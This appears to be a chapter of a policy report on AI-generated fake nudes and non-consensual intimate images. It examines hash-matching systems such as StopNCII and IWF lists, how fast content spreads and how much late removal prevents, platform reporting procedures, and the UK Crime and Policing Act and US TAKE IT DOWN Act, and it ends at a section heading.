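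Dalins and his co-authors, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images that police had classified as child exploitation material. After the researchers converted the images to other formats, 99.96 percent still matched, and about 95 percent kept exactly the same code. PDQ also matched most copies with short added text and nearly all those reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side. It did much worse when an edit removed or rearranged part of the picture, and it failed to match just over half of the images after one intrusive alteration. PDQ can generate extra codes to cover some of these edits, but the limit would then have to rise to nearly 60 differences, which would slow searches and increase false matches.

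Perceptual hashes match images by how similar they look, not by who is in them. Two fake nudes of the same girl in different poses should therefore not match, and similar pictures of two different people might.

### From a victim's phone to a platform

The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, runs StopNCII.org, which applies hash matching to intimate images of adults. Suppose a woman's former partner threatens to post a nude photo she once sent him. She selects the photo on her phone, which computes its hash and sends only the hash to StopNCII. StopNCII then shares the hash with participating platforms. If the man tries to upload the photo to one of them, the platform can detect the match and block him once it has confirmed that the photo is a non-consensual intimate image.

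The platform has to confirm this because StopNCII never sees the photo. Without that check, someone could submit the code of a news photograph or a rival's advertisement and have it blocked.

In November 2025 people were using StopNCII to protect 2 million images, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, and it had supported more than 785,000 cases, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). SWGfL listed 17 partners: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Reddit, Snap, X, Bluesky, Microsoft's search engine Bing, the link shortener Bitly, Pornhub's owner Aylo, OnlyFans, Patreon, PlayHouse, RedGIFs, F2F and Vivastreet. Meta also planned to share hashes of intimate images it had removed from its apps, which would protect some victims who had never heard of StopNCII.

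The 2 million figure counts images that people want blocked. SWGfL's announcement doesn't include how many uploads matched or how many platforms stopped, so readers can't work out from it how much sharing the system prevented. Many of the images may never have been uploaded, for instance because a blackmailer was bluffing. Submitting the code may still have helped those victims, since part of the harm is the fear that a picture will appear.

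Keeping the photo on the victim's phone protects her privacy but makes the system harder to improve. Ofcom knew of no way to convert a list of hashes from one hash function to another. If StopNCII adopted a better function, its users would probably have to hash their photos again, if they still had them. A hash can also reveal a little about the photo. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, trained software to reconstruct celebrity portraits from PhotoDNA hashes. The software produced face-like pictures, but none in which the person was recognisable.

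### Lists of child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs Report Remove with the counselling service Childline. A child signs in to a Childline account without having to disclose their identity and submits up to 50 images or videos in one report. An IWF analyst views the material, and if the analyst finds it illegal, the IWF computes a hash and shares it with internet companies. In 2025 the IWF acted on 1,175 of 1,894 reports, which contained 2,963 illegal images and 509 illegal videos, according to its *Analysis of Report Remove*. Platforms have good reason to trust these hashes more than StopNCII's, because an analyst has already judged the material.

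The IWF's full Hash List is much larger because most of it comes from other sources. It had 3,224,085 entries at the end of 2025, including 333,933 images added that year. The IWF's *2025 Annual Data & Insights Report* also reports a pilot of Image Intercept, a tool that checks uploads against known material. The tool scanned 12,607,541 items and found 16,339 matches, or about one in 770.

This is direct evidence that people still upload known images and that matching catches some of them. The catch rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many abuse images were among the other 12.6 million items. False matches also need attention because there are so many comparisons. Even if only one unrelated pair in a trillion matched, checking 12.6 million uploads against 3.2 million codes would produce about 40 false alarms.

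The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline in the United States, has its own hash database. It also offers Take It Down, a service for images taken of people when they were under 18, which is separate from the American law of the same name. Like StopNCII, the service computes the hash on the user's own device.

Outsiders can't easily check these lists, because possessing the original images is usually a crime. Ofcom warns that a wrong entry may therefore be hard to find, whether someone added it by mistake or on purpose.

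### A new fake has no hash

Hash matching can only block an image whose hash is already on a list, so a newly generated fake gets through the first time it is uploaded. Someone then has to find it, report it and get its hash to the platforms. If the abuser generates another version with a different pose or background, that version may need its own hash.

How much hash matching can block depends on more than the quality of the hash. Let u be the number of times people try to upload a picture and m the number of those attempts made before it is listed. Let s be the share of later attempts on participating services and d the share of copies that the hash recognises. The share of all attempts that the system can block is then

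(1 − m/u) × s × d.

Suppose people try to upload a fake 100 times, and the victim gets it listed after the first 20. If 60 percent of later attempts are on participating services and the hash recognises 95 percent of copies, matching can block 46 percent of all attempts. If the abuser has instead made five different versions, which people share equally often, and the victim has found only one, matching blocks 9 percent. A perfect hash would block just under 10 percent.

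Victims of fakes are at a further disadvantage because they may have no copy of the image to list. The woman whose former partner threatens her often has the original photo, so she can list it before he posts it. A girl whose classmate has run her beach photo through a nudifier doesn't have the result, and listing the beach photo would not reliably help because the edit may have changed too much of it. The girls in the Louisiana case, whose pictures circulated in disappearing messages, had nothing from which to compute a code.

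More children are reporting suspected fakes, which makes this gap more important. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says it acted on 268 of the 420 such reports made to Report Remove in the first half of 2026, compared with 221 of 397 in all of 2025. Some of the increase may come from greater awareness, because the IWF has been publicising the service. Children whose pictures fall short of the legal definition of abuse material are not protected by an IWF hash, although a humiliating picture can hurt without meeting that definition.

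Image generators can produce fakes faster than any hash list has grown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, whereas the IWF took about a decade to collect 3.2 million hashes. Many of the Grok images showed swimwear or invented people and would not qualify for such a list. But if even a tenth of the 3 million did, that would be almost as many new images as the IWF added in a year.

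### Sites and messages beyond the lists

A hash list can block images only on services that check uploads against it. According to Mortimer, general adult sites made up 26.8 percent of the places where Revenge Porn Helpline clients found their images in 2025, and only some of those sites belong to StopNCII partners. Telegram, which was not a StopNCII partner, accounted for 7.4 percent. The IWF found that image-hosting services made up 77 percent of the sites where it acted against CSAM, and that offenders quickly reposted deleted material on other domains.

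Private channels, such as email and direct messages, made up 19.6 percent of the helpline's locations. That figure probably understates their role for fakes, because a victim is unlikely to find a picture in a group chat she doesn't belong to. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message, so the messaging company's servers cannot compare the picture with a list of known images.

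The IWF wants messaging apps to check pictures on the sender's device before encrypting them. This would cover many more pictures, including those that pupils send each other. Apple proposed something similar in 2021, using its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, but abandoned the plan after widespread criticism over privacy. Checking on the device would also make the check easier to defeat. Ofcom points out that attackers can study software on their own devices and may be able to extract parts of the hash function or the list.

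### The dispute over robustness

Researchers disagree about how easily a determined person can alter a known picture so that it looks almost the same but no longer matches. In earlier studies, one attack succeeded on 73 percent of pictures against PDQ and another on 90 percent against PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues objected that these attacks were unrealistic, partly because they needed up to 8 million trial runs for PDQ and 30,000 for PhotoDNA.

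They ran their own tests on 100 photographs, limiting visible distortion and allowing at most about 5,000 trial runs. They then repeated the strongest attacks against a defence that randomly flips a tenth of the bits in each code.

| Hash | Highest success rate of any attack | Highest rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 28% | 2% |
| PhotoDNA | 92% | 27% |

Madden and colleagues concluded that all three hashes are notably robust. Their figures support this for PDQ, but barely support it for PhotoDNA unless platforms add the defence.

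Even the result for PDQ is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed more than 30 percent of the code, or at least 77 bits. A platform that follows the developers' advice would already miss a copy that differs in 31 bits. Flipping a tenth of PDQ's bits as a defence would introduce about 26 differences, most of the 30 that the platform allows, so the platform would have to accept looser matches or miss ordinary copies.

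*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to strengthen matching without replacing the hash. The system makes many slightly different versions of the two pictures being matched, compares them, and uses the majority result. It also makes invisible changes to the original before publication so that later copies are easier to recognise. Across eight hashes that use machine learning, the average success rate of attackers who knew every detail of the system fell from 98.6 to 11.8 percent. For attackers without access to the hash's inner workings, it fell from 20.6 to 1.3 percent.

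These large improvements would be difficult to reproduce with intimate images. Sun and colleagues did not test the defence on PDQ or PhotoDNA. A photographer can treat a picture before publishing it, but the victim of a fake can't, because the abuser publishes it. The repeated comparisons also require the original picture, which StopNCII deliberately never receives, although a victim's phone could perhaps compute the extra codes in advance.

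In 2022 Ofcom found little evidence on whether attacks on hash matching that work in the laboratory would work on a large scale against real platforms. Organised collectors of CSAM have the motive and patience to try them, but a pupil who forwards a picture to the class probably doesn't. In school cases, how well the hash resists attack therefore matters much less than whether anyone has added the picture's hash to a blocklist.

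### Hashing duties and the register in Britain

StopNCII depends on companies choosing to join. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026). The Act moves towards making participation compulsory, though less far than some descriptions suggest.

The Act gives platforms 48 hours to take down an intimate image after a valid report. The government's amendment also covers any other content that the provider identifies as "the same, or substantially the same" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). A cryptographic hash could find the identical copies that the US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers, but finding copies that are only substantially the same calls for something like PDQ. However, the British wording applies to copies that the provider has identified, so by itself it gives a company little reason to search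 for them.

Ministers must also designate a register that supplies information about NCII to internet services. The justice minister Baroness Levitt told the House of Lords that the Revenge Porn Helpline would most likely run it. Mortimer, who works for the helpline, says the Act mandates both hashing these images and sharing the hashes across the industry. But according to the UK government's factsheet, ministers can require platforms to share hashes with the register only through later regulations, after an evaluation.

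A register of confirmed images could be more useful than StopNCII's current list, because platforms would not have to judge each image again. But someone would have to view the images to confirm them, and many women use StopNCII because nobody at the charity sees theirs. The evaluation will have to determine who views the images and whether victims can refuse.

Ofcom's codes of practice may change what platforms do sooner. On 18 May the regulator confirmed that platforms and search services should use hash matching against NCII, including deepfakes, and expected the change to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved it, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026). A company may use other methods if they meet its legal duties, but following the code counts as compliance, so most large platforms will probably follow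 it. The Online Safety Act bars the codes from recommending that companies scan private messages.

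## How fast content spreads and how much a late removal prevents

Somebody has to find a picture before a platform can take it down or add it to a hash list. The more people have already seen the picture, the less either step prevents. On most social networks, the number of people who have seen it climbs steeply in the first hours and then levels off, so a day's delay matters far more in the first week than in the tenth.

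### The half-life of a post

Content half-life is the time a post takes to gather half of the reactions it will ever get. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026), a consultant's yearly set of estimates for the big platforms, puts it at 52 minutes on X, 86 minutes on Facebook, about 18 hours on Instagram and 10.6 days on YouTube. These averages draw on more than 5.6 million posts, but outsiders can't fully check the method, and the figure for TikTok and Snapchat is an implausible zero minutes. The estimates are more useful for ranking the platforms than for exact times.

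In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) studied public Facebook posts by news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The sample covered 2.6 million posts from 17,504 pages in the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research*. The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement (likes, comments, shares and similar reactions). After 48 hours, posts had collected 83.5 percent of their engagement.

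The remaining 16.5 percent is more than a constant half-life would leave. If a post's remaining engagement halved every three hours, it would halve 16 times in two days, leaving almost none. Real posts fade more slowly, and some last much longer than the median, so a late removal prevents more than the half-life alone implies.

### When one post leads to others

A harmful post also does damage through the posts it provokes. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled this with a Hawkes process, a kind of statistical model in which each event makes more events likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In their model a harmful post directly causes an average of n* further harmful posts. If n* is 0.75, then 100 posts cause 75 more, those cause about 56, and so on until the chain dies out. Counting the original, one post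 leads to

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 posts.

Now suppose that a platform removes every harmful post after a fixed delay. Each post then has time to cause only n_d others, and the total falls to 1 / (1 − n_d). The share of harm avoided is

(n* − n_d) / (1 − n_d).

Schneider and Rizoiu applied this to tweets from the second half of 2022. For the hashtag #climatescam, typical values were an n* of 0.75 and a half-life of about 7.5 minutes, and removal at 24 hours avoided about 29 percent of the harm. These figures imply an n_d of about 0.65, which means a post had already caused about 86 percent of its direct successors by the time the platform acted. Removal reduced the total from 4 posts to about 2.8.

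Preventing only 14 percent of the direct successors avoids 29 percent of the harm because the reduction compounds. A post that never appears has no successors of its own, and the platform also cuts short every post that does appear. This effect is larger for more viral content. In the table, the platform always removes a post after it has caused 80 percent of its direct successors.

| n* | n_d | Total posts without removal | Total posts with removal | Harm avoided |
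|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 38% |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 10.00 | 3.57 | 64% |

Part of the increase occurs because the formula counts the original post, which no removal can prevent and which makes up most of a small chain. Without the original post, the last column would run from 25 to 71 percent, so the pattern would remain but be less pronounced.

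Real data from the hashtag #americafirst show the same effect. Its typical n* was 0.44, and removal at 24 hours avoided only 13 percent of the harm, although its posts had a longer half-life. A platform would have had to remove the posts within 2.2 hours to avoid 20 percent of the harm, whereas for #climatescam it could have waited more than a day. Schneider and Rizoiu suggest that people who flag harmful content should focus on posts with an n* above 0.8.

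These percentages are probably too optimistic for a victim of a fake nude, because they assume that the platform also removes every harmful successor, each after the same delay. If it removed only the original and left the copies up, the harm avoided in the #climatescam case would drop from 29 to about 10 percent. A victim who has to find and report each copy herself is closer to that situation. The 29 percent also depends on the slow fade. If the tweets had decayed exponentially with the same half-life, removal after 24 hours would have prevented almost nothing.

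### How long illegal content stays up

The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. For *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected the 2024 records in which five platforms classed the content as illegal, and measured the time from posting to removal. They then fitted a curve to these times, assuming that every post still online has the same chance of removal each day.

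| Platform | Removals | Average delay on the fitted curve | Time until half the posts are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

The curve fits short delays reasonably well but underestimates how many posts stayed up for a very long time, which makes the averages optimistic. The averages also mix very different material, since copyright cases make up 92 percent of YouTube's removals. TikTok's records are more useful because they list intimate images separately. The average delay there was six days for 12,271 removals of non-consensual intimate images and five days for 1,249 removals of CSAM.

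TikTok reports much faster removal across videos that broke any of its rules. Of 175 million flagged videos in the last quarter of 2025, it removed 93.4 percent within 24 hours of posting, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Platforms attribute more than 99 percent of their decisions in the EU database to their own rules rather than to the law. If TikTok's software catches a nude at upload, the company may well record it as a breach of its rules, and the cases it labels illegal may be the slower ones that needed a legal judgement. Six days is therefore a poor estimate for a typical intimate image, but it does show that thousands of them stayed up for days.

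Truong and colleagues tested the effect of such delays by simulating a social network of 10,006 accounts, using real follower links from Twitter. Users in the simulation posted, reshared items from their feeds or did nothing, and about one post in 100 was illegal. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removals and 70 times for each removal delay, then compared how much illegal content the simulated users saw.

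When removal took less than about nine hours on average, it eliminated 95 to 100 percent of the illegal content, whether measured by its share of people's feeds, its views, or the number of people who saw any. When removal took one day on average, views and people reached each fell by only about 60 percent. Beyond an average of about 46 days, removal made no noticeable difference to the amount of illegal content in feeds. The fitted averages for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are all longer than 46 days.

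The 60 percent is about twice what Schneider and Rizoiu calculated for removal at 24 hours, but the two delays aren't equivalent. When the delay averages one day on this kind of curve, half of the posts are gone within 17 hours. The simulation also deletes a post from every feed at once, so no reshared copy survives.

The nine-hour result is more doubtful. The simulation appears to advance one day at a time, since it uses daily activity to set how much each user posts per step. It therefore can't represent the first few hours, when a real post on X gets most of its reactions. Removing every fake nude after eight hours would almost certainly prevent less than 95 percent of the views.

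The finding about very long delays is more believable for fast-moving feeds. It may understate how much a late removal prevents on YouTube, where people often find old videos and where Graffius estimates that half of a video's engagement comes after the first ten days.

### What removals prevented on Facebook

Measurements of real removals give lower figures than the simulation. Edelson and colleagues trained software to predict how much engagement a post would eventually get, then compared its predictions with the engagement that removed posts had received before they were taken down. Removal prevented only 24 to 30 percent of the predicted engagement.

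An earlier paper, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023), found much the same. The researchers examined 2,551 American news sources on Facebook around 6 January 2021, when a crowd stormed the US Capitol. They used surviving posts on the same page to estimate how much more engagement each removed post would have received. To test the method, they treated 10,000 surviving posts as if they had been deleted and predicted their later engagement. The predicted totals were within 5 percent of the true figures.

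In the three weeks before the riot, removed posts had typically been up for at least 21 hours, and removing them prevented 21.2 percent of their predicted engagement. Facebook then announced stricter rules and, from 12 January, began removing older posts. Removing posts that had been up for more than 30 hours prevented just 0.6 percent of their predicted engagement. The number of deleted posts would have made the response look vigorous, even though nearly all the engagement had already happened.

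The results for viral posts partly support Schneider and Rizoiu. Viral posts went on attracting engagement for longer, so removing them could have prevented a larger share of it. But Facebook also took longer to remove them, and prevented 22 percent of their engagement, compared with 20.5 percent for other posts. The delay mattered because 61 viral posts, fewer than 2 percent of the removals before the riot, had attracted 45 percent of the engagement.

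These studies can't show how well Facebook moderated overall. Goldstein and colleagues checked each post once a day, so they missed anything that Facebook blocked at upload and much of what it deleted within hours. For the removals they did observe, the figures probably overstate the benefit, since a post may have stayed up for most of a day after the last check that found it.

Estimates like these also assume that other people carry on as before. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested this in a simulation modelled on Italian tweets about Covid vaccines, banning the five accounts that their best method ranked as the worst spreaders of unreliable content. Deleting those accounts' activity from a finished run gave an estimated drop of 7.5 percentage points in the share of content that was unreliable. The drop was 5.9 points when the remaining users could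 react to the ban, because they reshared other unreliable posts instead.

That substitution matters less to an individual victim. If one girl's picture is removed from a chat and the pupils share another girl's instead, the first girl is still better off, though total abuse may hardly change.

### Time to discovery and time to respond

Every delay cited so far is measured from posting to removal, so it includes both the time before anyone notices the content and the time the platform takes to respond. A legal deadline shortens only the response time. Truong and colleagues think that much of the delay in the EU database comes before discovery, because most platforms report a median response of under 24 hours after a notice. The database doesn't record when a platform learned of the content, so nobody can separate the two periods for a particular post.

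The Facebook measurements show that how much a removal prevents depends heavily on how soon the victim finds the content. Suppose a fake nude attracts attention at the same pace as those news posts. If the victim finds it after three hours and the platform acts at once, about half of the engagement is still to come. If the platform takes 48 hours, as American law allows, only about 16 percent is left. But if she doesn't find the picture for a week, most of the damage that a quick response could have prevented has already happened, and cutting the response from 48 hours to one would prevent little more.

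Automatic detection can find harmful content sooner because it doesn't depend on a victim discovering it. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, and its software detected and took down 178 million of them, according to IT-Online. Those figures cover only videos that TikTok eventually caught, so they don't show how many harmful ones the software missed and nobody reported.

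### From news posts to intimate images

The Facebook studies support a recoverable share of perhaps 0.2 to 0.3 for a picture posted publicly on a fast-moving feed and removed after about a day. Removal within three hours might raise the share to 0.5. Both figures use engagement as a proxy for harm. Even if the share is 0.3, a developer could tolerate only about 1.4 times the risk per request that it could tolerate if remedies achieved nothing.

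Intimate images differ from the material in these studies in ways that could raise or lower the share. Edelson told Northeastern University that most of the removed posts were some kind of spam. They came from news and entertainment pages that already had an audience, and Facebook's recommendation system determined who else saw them. A fake nude of a private person may instead spread because people talk about her, and some viewers will leave no like or comment for a researcher to count.

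None of the studies measured private messages, which most of the perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* used to share their fakes. Everyone in a class chat of 30 might open a fake within an hour. Removing it that evening would prevent none of those views, though it might stop some pupils from forwarding it to another school.

Who sees the picture may also matter more than how many people do. Suppose 2,000 people would eventually see a fake, 20 of whom know the woman, and each view by someone she knows hurts her 100 times as much as a view by a stranger. Suppose also that removing the picture after one day prevents 500 of the views. If 18 of the 20 had already seen it, as might happen at a school, the removal prevents about 18 percent of the harm. If only two had, perhaps because the picture was on an obscure site that the others would have found months later by searching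 for her name, it prevents about 57 percent.

A late removal can be well worth making even if it prevents only a small share of a picture's views. After a month, the picture may have had nearly all the views it will ever get, but one of the remaining views could be from an employer looking up the person pictured before a job interview.

For weapon instructions, the number of views is an even worse guide to how much harm a late removal prevents. If 10,000 people read a post and only one of them wants to hurt anybody, the harm prevented depends on whether that person saved the text before the platform removed it.

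## Notice and removal in practice

When a platform's own software misses a fake nude, the person in the picture or someone acting for her has to report it. Under this notice-and-removal procedure, the platform then decides whether to take the picture down. Until May 2026, no federal law governed how American platforms handled such reports about adults. Platforms could legally ignore them, and at least one did.

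### What a victim has to do

Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting steps on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. They simulated a victim's experience, so their study describes the reporting forms but does not measure how often reports succeed.

Suppose a friend tells a woman that someone has posted a fake nude of her. She first has to find it, because a platform can't act on a report that doesn't say where the picture is. But her clicks while searching may count as interest and push the picture higher in search results and recommendations, and an abusive partner who has put spyware on her phone may see what she is looking for.

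Next she needs the right form. Most of the seven platforms require an account for in-app reports, so she may have to give personal data to the company showing the picture. All seven also offer at least one way to report without an account, but some discourage it. Snapchat warns that it may not be able to investigate fully without a username, and asks people to report both in the app and on a web form. Reddit prefers reports from logged-in users and does not accept screenshots as evidence.

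A woman reporting an AI-generated nude of herself then has to choose a category for the report. Reddit lists "Non-consensual intimate media" at the top level, while Facebook and Instagram put such images under bullying or adult content. Snapchat's closest option is "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which fits poorly because the image is fake.

Someone who reports a picture then has to wait, and none of the seven platforms gave a clear timeline or a way to ask follow-up questions. During the review, TikTok and X hide the picture from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else. That person can't tell from their own feed whether the picture has been removed, and has to ask a friend or use another account.

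Harlan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by the British domestic abuse charity Refuge, in which more than half of those who had reported intimate image abuse never heard back from the platform, and 41 percent had reported content more than three times to get a reply. The 13 victims interviewed for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) had similar complaints. One had blocked her abuser so often that Reddit no longer let her report him.

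If the picture is on other sites, she has to repeat all this on each of them. The abuser may also notice the removals and generate a new version.

When victims search for help, advertisements for paid services can push the platforms' own forms down the results, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, persuaded a federal court to halt a business that sold help against sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. The FTC (2026) accuses the business of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

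### Fifty test images on X

To test what a report achieves, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan posted on X 50 realistic AI-generated nudes of people who do not exist. Posing as the people pictured, they reported 25 images as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules forbid. They reported the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which requires platforms to act promptly on valid notices. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* tracked all 50 images for three weeks.

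X removed every image in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the images in the other group, did not respond to the reports, and took no action against the five accounts involved.

Chance can't explain such a difference, even in a sample of only fifty images. If X had normally removed even 12 percent of images reported as non-consensual nudity, the chance of seeing no removals among 25 would have been only about 4 percent, though the images came from only five accounts and so were not fully independent tests. The researchers also limited how many people saw the posts, and X may give little priority to images that few people have viewed. That might help explain why X ignored the nudity reports, but X still acted on the copyright reports.

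Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* that Li told the University of Michigan that X responds to legal pressure, not to its own stated policies. The audit supports this. X received more than 150,000 DMCA notices in 2021 and had a working system for handling them, because ignoring them could make it liable. Another US law, Section 230, shielded it from liability for most other user posts, including intimate images.

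The audit took place in 2024, a year before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and two years before platforms had to comply with its removal rules. Nobody appears to have published a similar test since. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the compliance deadline and found some way to report fakes on all but Apple's App Store. X had added a reporting option that mentions the Act. But Indicator checked only whether people could report fakes, not whether platforms removed what was reported, and X already had a reporting form in 2024. The sexualised images of children that stayed up on X for at least a week after the Grok episode also predate the deadline.

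### Why copyright is a poor substitute

Victims can't use copyright notices for every picture, because the copyright in a photo normally belongs to the person who took it. A woman can file a DMCA notice against a leaked selfie but usually not against a picture her former partner took, even if he took it secretly.

Fakes make copyright ownership harder to establish. If a woman took the beach photo that somebody fed into a nudifier, she can argue that the fake copies part of her photo. If a friend took the photo, the friend would have to make that argument. If a model generated the whole picture from a description or a set of training images, she may own no part of it.

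A DMCA notice requires the victim's full name and address, and platforms often forward notices to the person who posted the material. Some victims pay a service to file for them, but many cannot afford one. Copyright scholars disagree about using a law meant to protect creative work to remove such material, and some fear that doing so would distort the law.

Probably nobody owned a valid copyright in the 25 images that X removed in the audit, because American copyright law does not protect pictures made entirely by a machine. X evidently accepted the claims without checking them. This helps victims whose claims are weak, but it also helps anyone who wants to remove someone else's lawful post.

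### The Revenge Porn Helpline's results

British victims who get professional help do much better. Mortimer reports that the Revenge Porn Helpline had asked platforms to remove 20,841 images for clients who first contacted it in 2025, and another 4,165 for older cases. Platforms had removed more than 94 percent.

| Reports | Number | Outcome | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notices to X (Li and colleagues) | 25 images | All removed | Within 25 hours |
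| Nudity reports to X (Li and colleagues) | 25 images | None removed | Checked for three weeks |
| Reports to Reddit, first half of 2025 (Harlan and colleagues) | 137,536 reports | Action on 49.7% | Not given |
| Helpline reports for 2025 clients (Mortimer) | 20,841 images | Over 94% removed | Not given |

Reddit's figure is hard to interpret because the reports the company did not act on may include duplicates and pictures that broke no rule.

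The helpline and the audit had different results partly because the helpline's staff report images every day and know which channel each company uses, whereas the audit tested a report from an unknown user.

The two also dealt with different sites. X made up only 6.2 percent of the places where the helpline's clients found their images. Even if X had ignored every request, the helpline could have achieved something close to 94 percent if all the other sites had complied. (These are shares of locations, not of images, so the comparison is rough.)

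The audit and the helpline may differ most in how much time they allow for removal. The helpline counts an image as removed whether that took an hour or six months, so its figures would include an image that came down on the 22nd day, which the audit would count as a failure. Because so much of a post's audience sees it in the first two days, even a high eventual removal rate may prevent only a small share of views.

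A 94 percent removal rate for images can also leave far more than 6 percent of victims with images still online. Nearly 99 percent of the images showed women, and nearly a third of the 1,890 women who contacted the helpline said that someone had shared their intimate images. If all the images were of those women, each had roughly 35. If every image had an independent 94 percent chance of removal, only about one woman in nine would have all of hers removed. The true proportion is probably higher, because the remaining images are likely to be concentrated on a few sites that refuse all requests.

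The helpline can only report images that somebody has found in a place where outsiders can report them. It can do little about the 19.6 percent of locations that were private channels, or about fakes that victims never discover. These limits help explain why only 63 reports concerned synthetic images. Mortimer suggests that fakes are particularly likely to go unnoticed because many people who make them want their peers' approval for producing the "best" picture, so they have no need to contact the victim.

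Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that victims learn of 30 out of 100 fakes. If a fifth of those 30 are in private channels and platforms remove 94 percent of the rest, about 23 of the 100 come down. Raising the removal rate to 100 percent would remove only one or two more, while doubling the number that victims discover would remove about 23 more.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act has two parts, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). The first, which took effect immediately, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images without consent. It covers both authentic images and "digital forgeries", which include AI-made fakes, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*. The second requires platforms to remove such images on request, and gave them a year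 to prepare.

The removal duty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for user content. Regulators will probably include social media, messaging, gaming, and image and video sharing, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The duty also applies to services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a company that provides an image generator, since the company may not host anything that users post.

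A valid request has to contain:

- a signature, which can be electronic, from the person in the picture or someone authorised to act for her, such as a parent
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual
- contact details.

A removal request is much simpler than a copyright notice, because it doesn't matter who took the photo or whether a machine made it. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image, and it must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. If someone posts a fake of a woman on Monday and she sends a valid request at noon on Wednesday, the platform has until noon on Friday. If the abuser then posts a version with a different background, she has to send a new request, since the two images are not identical.

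The law leaves some important terms undefined. Orrick notes that it is unclear exactly what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find copies, and advises platforms to consider perceptual hashing. ZwillGen's *Unpacking The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Compliance Ambiguities* (2026) says the Act gives little guidance on what evidence of consent a platform should examine or how it should settle a dispute. If a woman reports a picture as non-consensual and the man who posted it produces a message in which she seems to agree, the platform has two days to decide whom to believe.

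A platform that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026). One missed request would be a trivial expense for a large company, but the penalties become substantial if it ignores thousands. A company that handled 1,000 valid requests the way X handled the 25 nudity reports could owe $53 million.

### Enforcement from May to December 2026

The FTC enforces the removal duty. A week before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X, to remind them of the duty. On 19 May the agency opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore a removal request or offer no way to make one (FTC, 2026). The next day it sent warning letters to a dozen companies that did not appear to be complying. It did not name them or formally find that they had broken the law. Federal prosecutors in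 New York meanwhile announced two arrests under the criminal part of the Act.

In September the FTC was still asking victims to file a complaint if a platform had not removed the picture or responded within 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The October case against the sextortion business was about deceiving customers, not a platform's failure to remove images. By early December there was no sign of a public lawsuit against any platform under the Act.

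Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of lawsuits doesn't show that the law has failed. The warnings may have been enough to make some companies comply. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many intimate images people report or how quickly the platforms remove them. Of the platforms that Harlan and colleagues studied, only X and Reddit clearly separated these reports from other complaints about nudity.

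Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expected uneven enforcement. She thought companies close to the Trump administration, particularly X, might face few consequences whatever they did, while politically weaker companies would hurry to comply. As long as the FTC keeps the names of the companies it warned secret, nobody can check whether she was right. Independent researchers could settle part of the question by repeating the Michigan test on several platforms, using requests that meet the Act's four conditions, and checking what is still up after 48 hours.

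### Wrongful removal

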